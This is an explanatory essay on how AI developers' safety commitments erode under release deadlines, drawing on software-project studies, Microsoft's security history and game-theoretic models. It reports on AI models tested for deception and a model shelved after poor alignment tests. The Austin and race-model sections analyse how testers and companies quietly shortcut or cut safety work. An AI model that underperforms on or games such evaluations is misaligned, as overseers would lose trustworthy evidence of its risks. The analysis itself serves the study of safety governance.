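# Erosion of AI safety commitments under release deadlines

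## What AI developers promise and how a model reaches release

A safety commitment is an AI developer's stated promise to do, fund, publish or refrain from something for the sake of safety. The companies building the most capable models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), have made such promises since 2023, some to governments and some in their own policies. Nearly all were voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have since turned parts of them into law. Many fall due shortly before a new model is released, when the company usually has a launch date in mind. If the safety work is unfinished on that date, the company has to either delay the launch or weaken or break its promise. Erosion refers to the weakening or breaking of these promises.

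### Five kinds of commitment

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that their own staff and outside experts would red-team major new models, or deliberately attack them to find out what harm they can do. The text, available in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, lists biological and cyber risks among the subjects but doesn't specify how many testers or days of testing are required.

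Other commitments concern safeguards, which are measures such as misuse filters, monitoring or protection against theft that lower the risk from a model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to deploying any model with what it calls High capability only after it has safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

A company can also promise resources such as staff, money or computing power. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a pledge to fund and finish "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-equipped attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on its public roadmap that it had chosen two such projects and begun work. That met its goal of launching them, which is separate from its pledge to finish them.

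Disclosure commitments are promises about what developers will publish. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would keep publishing its safety findings with each frontier model release. Such findings usually appear in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks.

The most demanding promise is to hold a model back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below limits they had set beforehand.

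### The documents

Companies signed the White House commitments in three rounds. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the signatories of July 2023, eight more companies that September, and Apple a year later. Red-teaming is one of the eight commitments. The companies also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on significant releases, research societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

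The model-specific promises of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, so a company some way behind the leaders could have released model after model without being required to red-team any of them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced model. This extended the promises to companies behind the leaders but still excluded any release that only equals the last one, or that is smaller and cheaper. The companies intended both versions to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

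*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report on PBS, noted on the day they were announced that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Wang and colleagues, who later gave the signatories an average score of 53%, found that the commitments were often vaguely worded and included no mechanism for monitoring.

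The Seoul commitments cover method in more detail. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates from 21 May 2024, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and assign "sufficient resources" to the work. It also undertook to disclose and explain any change in its approach publicly, which gives outsiders a standard for judging later rewrites. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and those thresholds determine how strict its promise to hold back is.

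A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve such policies in December 2025. Most follow a similar process. The company identifies a way a model could cause disaster, such as by coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this becomes realistic, and tests its models against it. A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards, and if they are not ready, the company stops deploying or developing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

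OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path.

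Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026, after METR's count. The framework now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other cases, it says it "would strongly consider" a pause.

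The newest document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

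### From training to launch

Work on a model begins with pretraining, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Only a few commitments apply this early. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and the duty to protect model weights starts as soon as the weights exist.

Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks. This stage has made model updates more frequent. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could sometimes improve models without a major new training run, and that its evaluations would have to keep up with the faster pace. It responded with a growing suite of automated tests, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. If a model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold during this stage, the company's safeguards are due then, before release.

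Internal testing overlaps with this training. Staff measure the model against the capability thresholds and look for deception or other misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. Such a review is a launch gate, a check that a model must pass before release.

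External evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test a model or review its safety evidence, need access while there is still time to act on what they find. Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that they had several months with snapshots of the model at different stages of training and safety work. Developers are due to meet their testing commitments at this stage and during internal testing. An early snapshot gives testers more time but differs slightly from the model that is released.

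A developer can't know exactly which safeguards a model needs until it has been tested, but a prudent one starts work on them earlier. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company had already begun tightening security during development, and it planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model met the threshold and required stronger safeguards. It released GPT-6 Astra to the public the same month.

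At OpenAI, the leadership then decides whether to release the model, on the advice of the safety group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway. This is when a company has to keep any promise to hold back a model, and the executives who decide are also responsible for its revenue.

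OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with" each release, so its reports should appear at launch. The White House signatories promised reports but set no date, which makes it harder to establish that a report is late. Anthropic publishes its broader Risk Reports every three to six months rather than at each launch, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

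Resource commitments do not naturally fit any step in this sequence. Safety research can fall behind for a year without stopping a launch, unless someone has made that research a condition of sign-off.

### What sets the date

Competition creates much of the pressure to release. A model that leads the field in September may trail it in November, so a developer that delays release loses what the model would have earned in between. Anthropic gives a version of this argument as the reason for its 2026 rewrite, saying that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A developer with a lead has more room to delay. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could wait with its next large models because an OpenAI release had just fallen through.

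Announced events also make delays harder, since a company that has invited developers and the press to a conference cannot postpone a release by three weeks without anyone noticing. Business customers plan their own products around a promised model, and investors who have paid for the chips want revenue from them. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general has alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI says that it is pacing its releases and that its new requirements slow them down.

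The time between model releases is now short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after poor results in alignment tests, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers had several months to test GPT-4o. Testing that long no longer fits between releases, so it must either overlap with the work on several models or skip some of them.

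### Five outcomes, and when a change counts as erosion

A developer whose safety work is running late has five options, which it can combine: test less than it promised, launch with a safeguard missing, publish the report late, change the rule so that the model complies, or move the date. Only moving the date keeps the commitment intact. OpenAI delayed training in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security behind the pause brought significant costs and delays.

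A company erodes a safety promise when it weakens the promise to save time or money or to protect its competitive position, and would not have done so otherwise. A revision is justified if new evidence about risks or methods would have led the company to make it even with no launch pending. For example, the company may learn that a test measures nothing useful, or that a risk is smaller than it feared, and it would then be wrong to carry on as before.

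Causes are often mixed, and observers disagree about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice, but leaves open whether the change will do good overall. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views can be right, because a company can break a promise and be candid about doing so.

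An outsider trying to tell erosion from revision would first need dated copies of the old and new texts, because some changes are silent revisions, material changes that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. They would also need to know when the company learned that its next model would miss the old standard, and whether it changed the rule before or after that. Finally, they would need to be able to inspect the evidence behind the change, and that evidence would have to concern risk, not just convenience. Texts and dates are often public, but schedules, draft test plans and sign-off minutes mostly are not. Wang and colleagues could likewise score only what companies had published, and they acknowledged that a company might have kept a promise without leaving public proof.

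Anthropic says it will strive not to make its roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it has confirmed that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, and judged that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise. An outsider without access to the company's files could check only the public acknowledgement.

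## What software projects deliver compared with what was specified

AI developers' schedules are mostly private, but researchers have had better access to ordinary software companies, which face a similar problem. These companies specify what a product should do and how well, set a release date, and often run short of time. Studies of what happens next go back three decades and vary widely in quality.

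### The CHAOS figures and their critics

The most widely quoted numbers come from *CHAOS* (1995), for which the Standish Group, an American research firm, surveyed 365 IT managers about 8,380 applications. Only 16.2% of projects finished on time, on budget and with every planned feature, and companies cancelled another 31.1%. The remaining 52.7% were "challenged", meaning late, over budget or short of features. Challenged projects had, on average, 61% of the features originally specified. The average was 74% at small companies, 65% at medium-sized ones and 42% at large ones.

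The 61% figure excludes successful and cancelled projects. Including successful projects at 100% raises the average for finished projects to about 70%. Also including cancelled projects at zero lowers the average for all projects to about 48%.

In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken (2006) challenged the Standish report's best-known figure, an average cost overrun of 189%. They found three inconsistent descriptions of the figure in Standish publications, and when they recalculated it from Standish's breakdown of overruns, they got about 89%. Three surveys from 1984 to 1992 had found an average of 33% or 34%. In a later publication, Standish also described asking executives "to share failure stories", which would have skewed the sample towards bad projects. When they asked how Standish had selected its projects, the firm replied that telling them would be like giving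 away its business for free.

Jørgensen and Moløkken did not examine the feature figure. It is consistent with the breakdown printed beside it, which allows any average from about 54% to 77%. But a request for failure stories would lower the reported share of delivered features, just as it raises reported cost overruns.

The computer scientists Eveleens and Verhoef made a different objection in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010). They applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and concluded that the definitions measure how well a company forecasts, but penalize errors in only one direction, so a company that pads its budget and promises few features will look successful. Any score for kept promises, including one for AI developers, has the same problem, because a company can improve it by promising less.

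The Standish Group's later figures are hard to compare with its first ones. InfoQ, a software news site, reported suspicions that the firm had changed its methods without disclosing it. The firm's founder attributed the shifts in its figures to real changes in the industry. *Extreme CHAOS* (2001) put the share of required features delivered at 67%, but it redescribed the 1994 figure as the share of the final product made up of required features, which is a different quantity. *CHAOS Summary 2009* again gave 67%.

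Many finished projects therefore probably lacked a substantial part of what their specifications listed, though the size of the typical shortfall is unknown. A shortfall can also be a good thing. The Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015* (2015) found that customers were more satisfied when they received far fewer features than they had specified, and noted that people never use most features.

The evidence that projects run late is firmer. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60–80% of projects overran on effort, schedule or both, with average cost overruns of 30–40%. Standish's 1994 figure for the average time overrun was 222%, but the firm's own breakdown makes sense only if projects took 222% of the planned time, a little over twice as long as planned. For 2008, the firm reported an average time overrun of 79%. So release dates in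 ordinary software often move, even though managers also cut features to protect them.

### Features followed through real projects

*What Happened to Our Features?* (Wnuk, Regnell and Karlsson, 2009) used a company's own records rather than a survey, which depends on what managers remember and choose to report. The company had more than 5,000 employees and made embedded systems, meaning software built into devices. It kept a list of planned features and updated it every week after a board had decided what to add or remove. The researchers traced each feature through three large projects.

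| Project | Features considered | Weeks observed | Scope changes | Changes per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 223 | 77 | 237 | 1.1 |
| B | 531 | 39 | 807 | 1.5 |
| C | 174 | 20 | 43 | 0.2 |

Descoping (removing planned features or tasks mid-project) outweighed additions in all three projects. Under the company's guidelines, most scope decisions should have been made by the second of four planning milestones, but in project A most came later. Large cuts were still being made about 300 days after that project began, when developers may already have put considerable work into the removed features.

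A requirements manager helped the researchers find the reasons for 120 removals in project A. Stakeholders' business decisions accounted for 33%, and a lack of time and people directly accounted for 29%. Changes to the product range accounted for 9%, and the remaining reasons included unclear requirements and dependence on suppliers.

One episode in project A is especially relevant to safety work. Shortly after the fourth milestone, when the scope was supposed to be final, the company added a batch of features to improve performance. It later removed them, mainly because it had too few developers.

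Wnuk and colleagues picked the three projects they found most interesting, partly because their scope had changed so much. The scope of the company's other projects probably changed less. The study also covers only one company.

Bjarnason, Wnuk and Regnell (2012), in *Are You Biting Off More Than You Can Chew?*, looked for the causes at what appears to be the same company. They studied overscoping, which means giving a project more work than its resources allow. They interviewed nine practitioners, all of whom recognised the problem, and then presented the results to six others, who filled in a questionnaire.

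The six questionnaire respondents each divided 100 points among the causes. A constant inflow of new requirements received 275 of the 600 points, and an unclear overall goal received 140. Scope and deadlines imposed by management received 20, but this is weak evidence about the role of deadlines, because one respondent added that cause and the other five did not have it on their forms.

All six people had seen overscoping lead to both delays and quality problems. A software project manager described a team that had no spare capacity by the fourth milestone. Customers always made more requests after that point, so the team had to deliver late or deliver something worse. A tester said managers had ignored early cost estimates and that this contributed to insufficient testing. In these accounts, the problems began long before the deadline, when the company accepted more work than it could do,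 and affected testers later because they worked near the end.

The company then began planning all its releases from one continuously updated priority list and put developers, testers and a customer representative in the same teams. Staff told Bjarnason and colleagues that overscoping continued but the company threw away less work.

### Quality requirements

A specification contains functional requirements, which describe what a product does, and quality requirements, which describe how well it does it, such as how securely or reliably. A promise that an AI model will not help someone build a weapon is closer to a quality requirement than to a functional one.

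Berntsson Svensson, Gorschek and colleagues (2011), in *Quality Requirements in Industrial Practice*, interviewed a product manager and a project leader at each of eleven companies in Sweden. On average, the interviewees estimated that their companies dropped 19% of quality requirements after including them in a project. The main reasons they gave were poor cost estimates, a lack of resources, and the lower priority of quality compared with functions. One project leader said that "if we remove [quality requirements] we can deliver on time".

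The 19% is an average of guesses that sometimes differed widely. At one company, the product manager estimated that 60% of quality requirements were lost in a typical project, while the project leader estimated 3% for the same project. Berntsson Svensson and colleagues give no equivalent rate for functional requirements, so their figure cannot show that quality requirements are lost more often than functional ones.

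At nine of the eleven companies studied, the product manager said someone analysed the consequences of dropping a quality requirement, but the project leader said nobody did. More than half of these product managers added that the analysis happened only if the cut directly affected customers. Companies selling to other businesses were more likely to drop qualities that customers could not see, such as how easy the software was to test or maintain.

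Olsson, Wnuk and Gorschek (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Decision making for Quality Requirements*, counted features at a maker of hand-held devices, where product managers decided what went into each release. Of the 4,446 features the company considered between 2010 and 2015, 196 were mainly about quality, and 59 of those concerned security. These counts understate the attention quality received, since functional features can also include security requirements. Quality features rose from about 2% of the total while the company was racing to enter and expand in a new market to about 6% once the market had matured.

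Quality proposals were also less likely to reach development during the period of fastest growth, when the median share was 38%, compared with 50% to 100% in the other periods. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, because the growth period contained only about 30 such proposals. The company was also rebuilding the software's architecture at the time, which took much of its developers' effort.

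Most of the evidence on security comes from asking practitioners about their priorities. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025) reports, from interviews with 26 industry experts, that most companies tried to design security in from the start but had to put functionality first. In *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (2020), researchers and practitioners agreed that companies often give quality requirements too little priority, sometimes ignore them, and need a lot of time to test them.

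In interviews reported in *The current state of security* (2024), some German software companies were willing to neglect security when it competed with features. One interviewee called security "a close number two". Others put it first, including one who explained that their company worked in a regulated environment.

Companies seem to choose visible functions over security when they have time for only one. But they also drop many functions, and the interviews are better evidence of how managers rank the two than of how often companies drop each.

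### Two Microsoft cases

Longhorn was Microsoft's working name for the successor to Windows XP. One of its main planned features was WinFS, a storage system that would let people search and link documents, messages and contacts across different programs. In August 2004, with the project far behind schedule, Microsoft announced a 2006 target for Longhorn and removed WinFS from the release to meet it. Its engineers also restarted much of the work from the more stable code of Windows Server 2003. In 2006, Microsoft gave up on releasing WinFS as a separate product. Longhorn's date slipped again, and consumers could not buy it, under the name Windows Vista, until January 2007.

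Microsoft could remove WinFS because the rest of Windows worked without it, and users kept the storage system they already had. The cut was also visible to anyone who installed Vista. If Microsoft had instead saved time by dropping a third of its security tests, buyers would not have noticed.

In another case, Microsoft accepted a delay to fix security flaws. In 2001 the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's server software, and customers began to question whether they could rely on it. Bill Gates wrote to all employees in January 2002 that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. The Windows division then stopped developing features. About 8,500 people took security training, worked out how an attacker might get into each component, and searched the code for flaws. Microsoft had planned a month for this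 work, but it took about two, and Windows Server 2003 came out late, in April 2003.

A push like this depends on a chief executive's attention, which eventually shifts. So in 2004 Microsoft made it a standing process, the Security Development Lifecycle, which added security work to every phase of development, as *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) recounts. Near the end of a project, a central security team carried out a Final Security Review. If the product was not ready, its developers had to fix the problems before Microsoft released it. Product teams knew from the start that they had to allow time for the review, and the reviewers were not on the team with the deadline.

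Two of the process's designers at Microsoft, Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, later compared how many serious security bulletins the company had issued for two server systems over similar periods after release. Windows 2000 had 62 and Windows Server 2003 had 24. This is the company's own count, and the newer system also had more of its optional services switched off by default, so the reviews do not explain the whole drop. The reviews also missed a flaw, present in Windows Server 2003 and older versions, through which the Blaster worm spread in August 2003. The process has not prevented later disputes, such as the one over Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft delayed in 2024.

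Microsoft was also unusually well placed to wait, because it dominated its market and its customers were asking for better security. Few AI developers can rely on either advantage.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

These studies are useful mainly for showing which kinds of work are easy to cut and who notices the cuts. Their percentages do not predict how many AI safety promises will fail, because most of the companies made phones, control systems or business software, often on schedules of a year or more, and they were right to drop some of the features.

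Some AI safeguards, such as misuse filters and monitoring systems, are separate components like WinFS, so a developer can launch without them and add them later. The safety of the model itself cannot be separated this way, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. Developers find out how the model behaves by testing it after training. When GPT-6.1 Astra had poor alignment results, OpenAI could not remove the part responsible and ship the rest, the way Microsoft removed WinFS from Longhorn.

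Ordinary quality requirements are partly like this too. Berntsson Svensson and colleagues found that their cost was hard to estimate because they tended to affect large parts of a system at once. But engineers can usually trace a security flaw to particular code and rewrite that code, whereas training a model further to correct one behaviour may change others, so the developer has to test again. Cuts to testing are worse than they first appear because a company that shortens its tests, unlike one that drops a feature, does not know what it has missed.

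The people affected also differ. Microsoft changed course after its customers complained, and many of the Swedish product managers looked into the consequences of a cut only when it affected customers. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model may never have used the model, and the model's paying users may prefer an earlier release. Breaking a promise can still damage an AI developer's reputation when no customer objects, because AI developers have made many of their promises in public. The companies in these studies mostly did not face this pressure.

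How a developer releases a model determines whether it can repair the model after launch. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, so it can add a filter, replace the model or withdraw it for everyone at once. In this respect, hosted models are easier to fix than Windows was. Microsoft published a patch for the Blaster flaw almost a month before the worm appeared, but many users had not installed it. Some late safety work on a hosted model can therefore reasonably continue after launch if the risk in the meantime is small.

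Withdrawing a model does not undo an attack that someone has already carried out with its help. It also does nothing about dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or the model misbehaving while the company's staff are using it.

If the developer publishes the weights, it has to finish any safety work the published version needs before release. Anyone can keep a copy, run it without the developer's filters, and train it further to remove whatever restraint it learned. The developer can release a safer version later, but it cannot make anyone switch to it.

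## Why a fixed date squeezes safety work

A fixed launch date tends to take more time from safety work than from other work, even at a company whose staff care about safety. This is partly because of the order in which the work happens.

### Work at the end of the schedule

A 16-week plan might allow 12 weeks for building a product and four for testing it. If building takes 25% longer than planned, it ends after 15 weeks. If the launch date doesn't move, the testers have one week instead of four, a cut of 75%. This can happen without anyone deciding that testing matters less, because building comes first and uses up the time.

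When the release date is fixed, the share of testing time lost equals the building overrun multiplied by the ratio of building time to testing time. In this plan the ratio is 12 to 4, so a 25% overrun removes 75% of the testing time. An overrun of one third would remove all of it, and average cost overruns in software are about that large.

Testers also need to finish early enough for someone to fix what they find. If they have one working week and find a serious problem on the fourth day, the developers have one day to fix it and test again. Adding people at that stage may not help. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) cites Frederick Brooks's rule from the 1970s that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

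Overlapping the two stages reduces the damage. Suppose testers can do half their work on early versions while building continues, which leaves two weeks of testing for the end. With the same overrun, they then lose one week, or 25% of their testing instead of 75%. If they can do three quarters of the work early, they lose nothing. They also find some problems early enough to fix them.

Moving half the testing forward works only if the company keeps the launch in week 16. The move frees two weeks in the schedule, so a manager may be tempted to launch in week 14. With a 25% overrun, building would then end a week after the launch date.

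Many software teams already test during development. *The Role of Time Pressure in Software Projects* (Basten, 2017) contrasts sequential development, which leaves testing until near the end, with agile development, in which teams design, build and test in short repeated cycles. This overlap helps AI developers less, because after further training they have to repeat some of the tests on the final model.

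### Austin's model of hidden shortcuts

Testers who run out of time can quietly do less instead of asking for more. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School described a team that was late installing software in a new factory. The team took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but by then their role would be less obvious. They met the deadline, and a few months later the software failed and shut down the plant. According to INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

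Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, used game theory to work out when people take such shortcuts. In his model, two programmers, here called Ana and Ben, work for the same manager. Each receives a deadline that may be impossible to meet without a shortcut, and neither knows whether the other's deadline is realistic. A programmer with an impossible deadline can either report a delay or take a shortcut that the manager won't detect. The choice depends on four quantities:

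- *p* is the probability that a deadline is impossible.
- *C* is the career penalty for reporting a delay when the other programmer appears to be on time.
- *Q1* is the penalty each programmer suffers if one of them takes a shortcut, since poor quality hurts the reputation of everyone at the company.
- *Q2* is the penalty each suffers if both take shortcuts.

The career penalty is the largest of the three penalties and *Q1* the smallest. Suppose Ana has an impossible deadline and expects Ben to be honest about his delays. If she reports hers, she looks bad only if Ben's deadline was realistic, which has probability 1 − *p*. Her expected penalty is therefore (1 − *p*) × *C*. A shortcut would cost her *Q1*, so she takes it when

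(1 − *p*) × *C* > *Q1*.

Honest reporting is therefore stable only if *p* is at least 1 − *Q1*/*C*. With *C* = 4 and *Q1* = 2, that threshold is 0.5. If 40% of deadlines are impossible, Ana loses 2.4 on average by reporting a delay, so she takes the shortcut. If 60% are impossible, she loses 1.6 on average by reporting, so she reports the delay.

This implies that very tight deadlines can reduce shortcuts. Managers who worry about shortcuts usually add slack, which makes impossible deadlines rarer. But it also makes anyone who misses a deadline stand out more, so people still take shortcuts when a deadline is impossible. If managers instead set deadlines so tight that most people miss them, missing one carries little stigma and people can be honest. INFORMS summarised his advice as keeping two sets of dates, with padded estimates for planning and tight targets for the programmers.

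Tight deadlines don't guarantee honesty, though. If Ana expects Ben to take shortcuts, he will always appear to be on time, so she always loses *C* by reporting a delay. She is therefore better off taking a shortcut, however common impossible deadlines are. Above the threshold, a team can settle into either honest reporting or shortcuts, and Austin assumed it would settle into honest reporting.

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiments on the model, with students in Germany and a theoretical threshold of 0.5. In the first, 48 students chose between abstract options for money. They took shortcuts on 75% of the impossible deadlines when 40% of deadlines were impossible, but on only 21% when 90% were. In the second experiment, 124 students did simple web programming tasks, and the rate fell from 58% to 40%. This second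 decline was not statistically significant when the researchers compared pairs of students instead of individual decisions.

The second experiment also counts against using Austin's advice in practice, because a manager who followed it would have received worse work overall. The students took shortcuts on 92 of 352 tasks when 40% of deadlines were impossible, and on 127 of 352 when 90% were. They were less likely to take a shortcut on any given impossible deadline, but there were more than twice as many of them.

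Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering on his blog *The Shape of Code*, called the analysis interesting but of no practical use, because nobody can reasonably estimate the quantities in it. He suggested regular code reviews, which make it more likely that someone will notice a lone shortcut.

Some of Austin's assumptions fit safety testing at an AI company well. A tester who spends three days trying to draw out a dangerous ability and one who spends three weeks may both report that the model doesn't have it. A manager who sees only the result can't tell how hard the tester tried. The penalty for poor quality is probably smaller than in ordinary software, though, because much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on outsiders. If *Q1* is 1 instead of 2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which makes honest reporting harder to sustain.

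The assumption that the two deadlines are independent fits less well. Everyone working on an AI model has the same launch date, so when training runs late, most teams are late together, which should make a delay easier to admit. But if the safety testers finish last, they may get the blame for the whole delay. Basten and colleagues also expect the model to apply less where programmers work closely together or help estimate how long their work will take. A company can routinely miss its internal targets, as Austin recommended, but not the dates it has announced to customers.

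### The cost of delay

Austin's model covers shortcuts that staff hide from their managers. Executives can also decide openly to launch before the safety work is finished. That decision depends largely on the cost of delay, which is what a developer loses for each unit of time it postpones a release.

Suppose a company is considering *w* more weeks of testing, and each week of delay costs it *L*. The extra testing would lower the probability of a serious harm by *d*. The harm would cost *H* in total, and the company would bear a share *s* of that through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation. If it considers only its own finances, it waits when

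*s* × *d* × *H* > *w* × *L*.

For example, take a company that loses $50 million a week and is considering a three-week delay, at a cost of $150 million. The extra testing would lower the chance of a $20 billion harm from 3% to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $400 million. If the company would bear 10% of the harm, its own share of that benefit is only $40 million, so it launches on time. It would have to expect to bear more than 37.5% before waiting paid off. (These figures are only illustrative.)

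Comparing $400 million with $150 million is only a rough guide to what would be best for everyone. Some of the company's loss is a rival's gain, so society loses less from the delay than the company does. But users also go three weeks without a useful product, and that loss could be large if, for instance, the model speeds up medical research. A company that cared equally about everyone would therefore sometimes launch on time too.

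Uncertainty about *d* makes waiting harder to defend. The finance department can estimate *L* from orders and sales forecasts, but nobody has comparable records for estimating *d*. If the testers can say only that *d* lies between 0.1 and 5 percentage points, the expected benefit in this example is anywhere from $20 million to $1 billion. Each side of the argument can then pick a number that suits it. If the executives would launch whatever the tests found, *d* is zero, and the extra testing costs money with no expected benefit.

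The people making this judgment are usually short of time themselves. Kuutila and colleagues report that most studies of risky choices have found that people take more risks under time pressure.

### How rivals change the choice

A developer loses more by delaying a release when it has competitors, and the delay does less good if one of them is about to release something equally dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity is 0 if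 a team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

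*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and face an 80% risk. If the two teams had only half as much enmity, they would choose full safety.

Information usually makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, setting its safety level at the lead divided by *e*. A narrow lead therefore means a low safety level, though a leader far enough ahead can still be fully safe. For two teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%. This is a problem for promises to publish, because a report on a new model's capabilities also shows rivals how far behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need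 to agree on slowing down.

More rivals don't always mean more risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety, only weak teams cut corners. The more competitors a weak team has, the less likely it is to win.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, but real AI companies release new systems every few months, and the company in second place still earns money. The model is therefore more useful for showing which conditions weaken precautions than for estimating the risk of disaster.

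### Studies of people under time pressure

Moderate pressure can improve work. An old idea in psychology, the Yerkes–Dodson law, is that people perform better as they become more alert, up to a point, and then worse. Some researchers distinguish "challenge" pressure, such as knowing that finishing on time is important, from "hindrance" pressure, such as an impossible schedule or constant switching between tasks.

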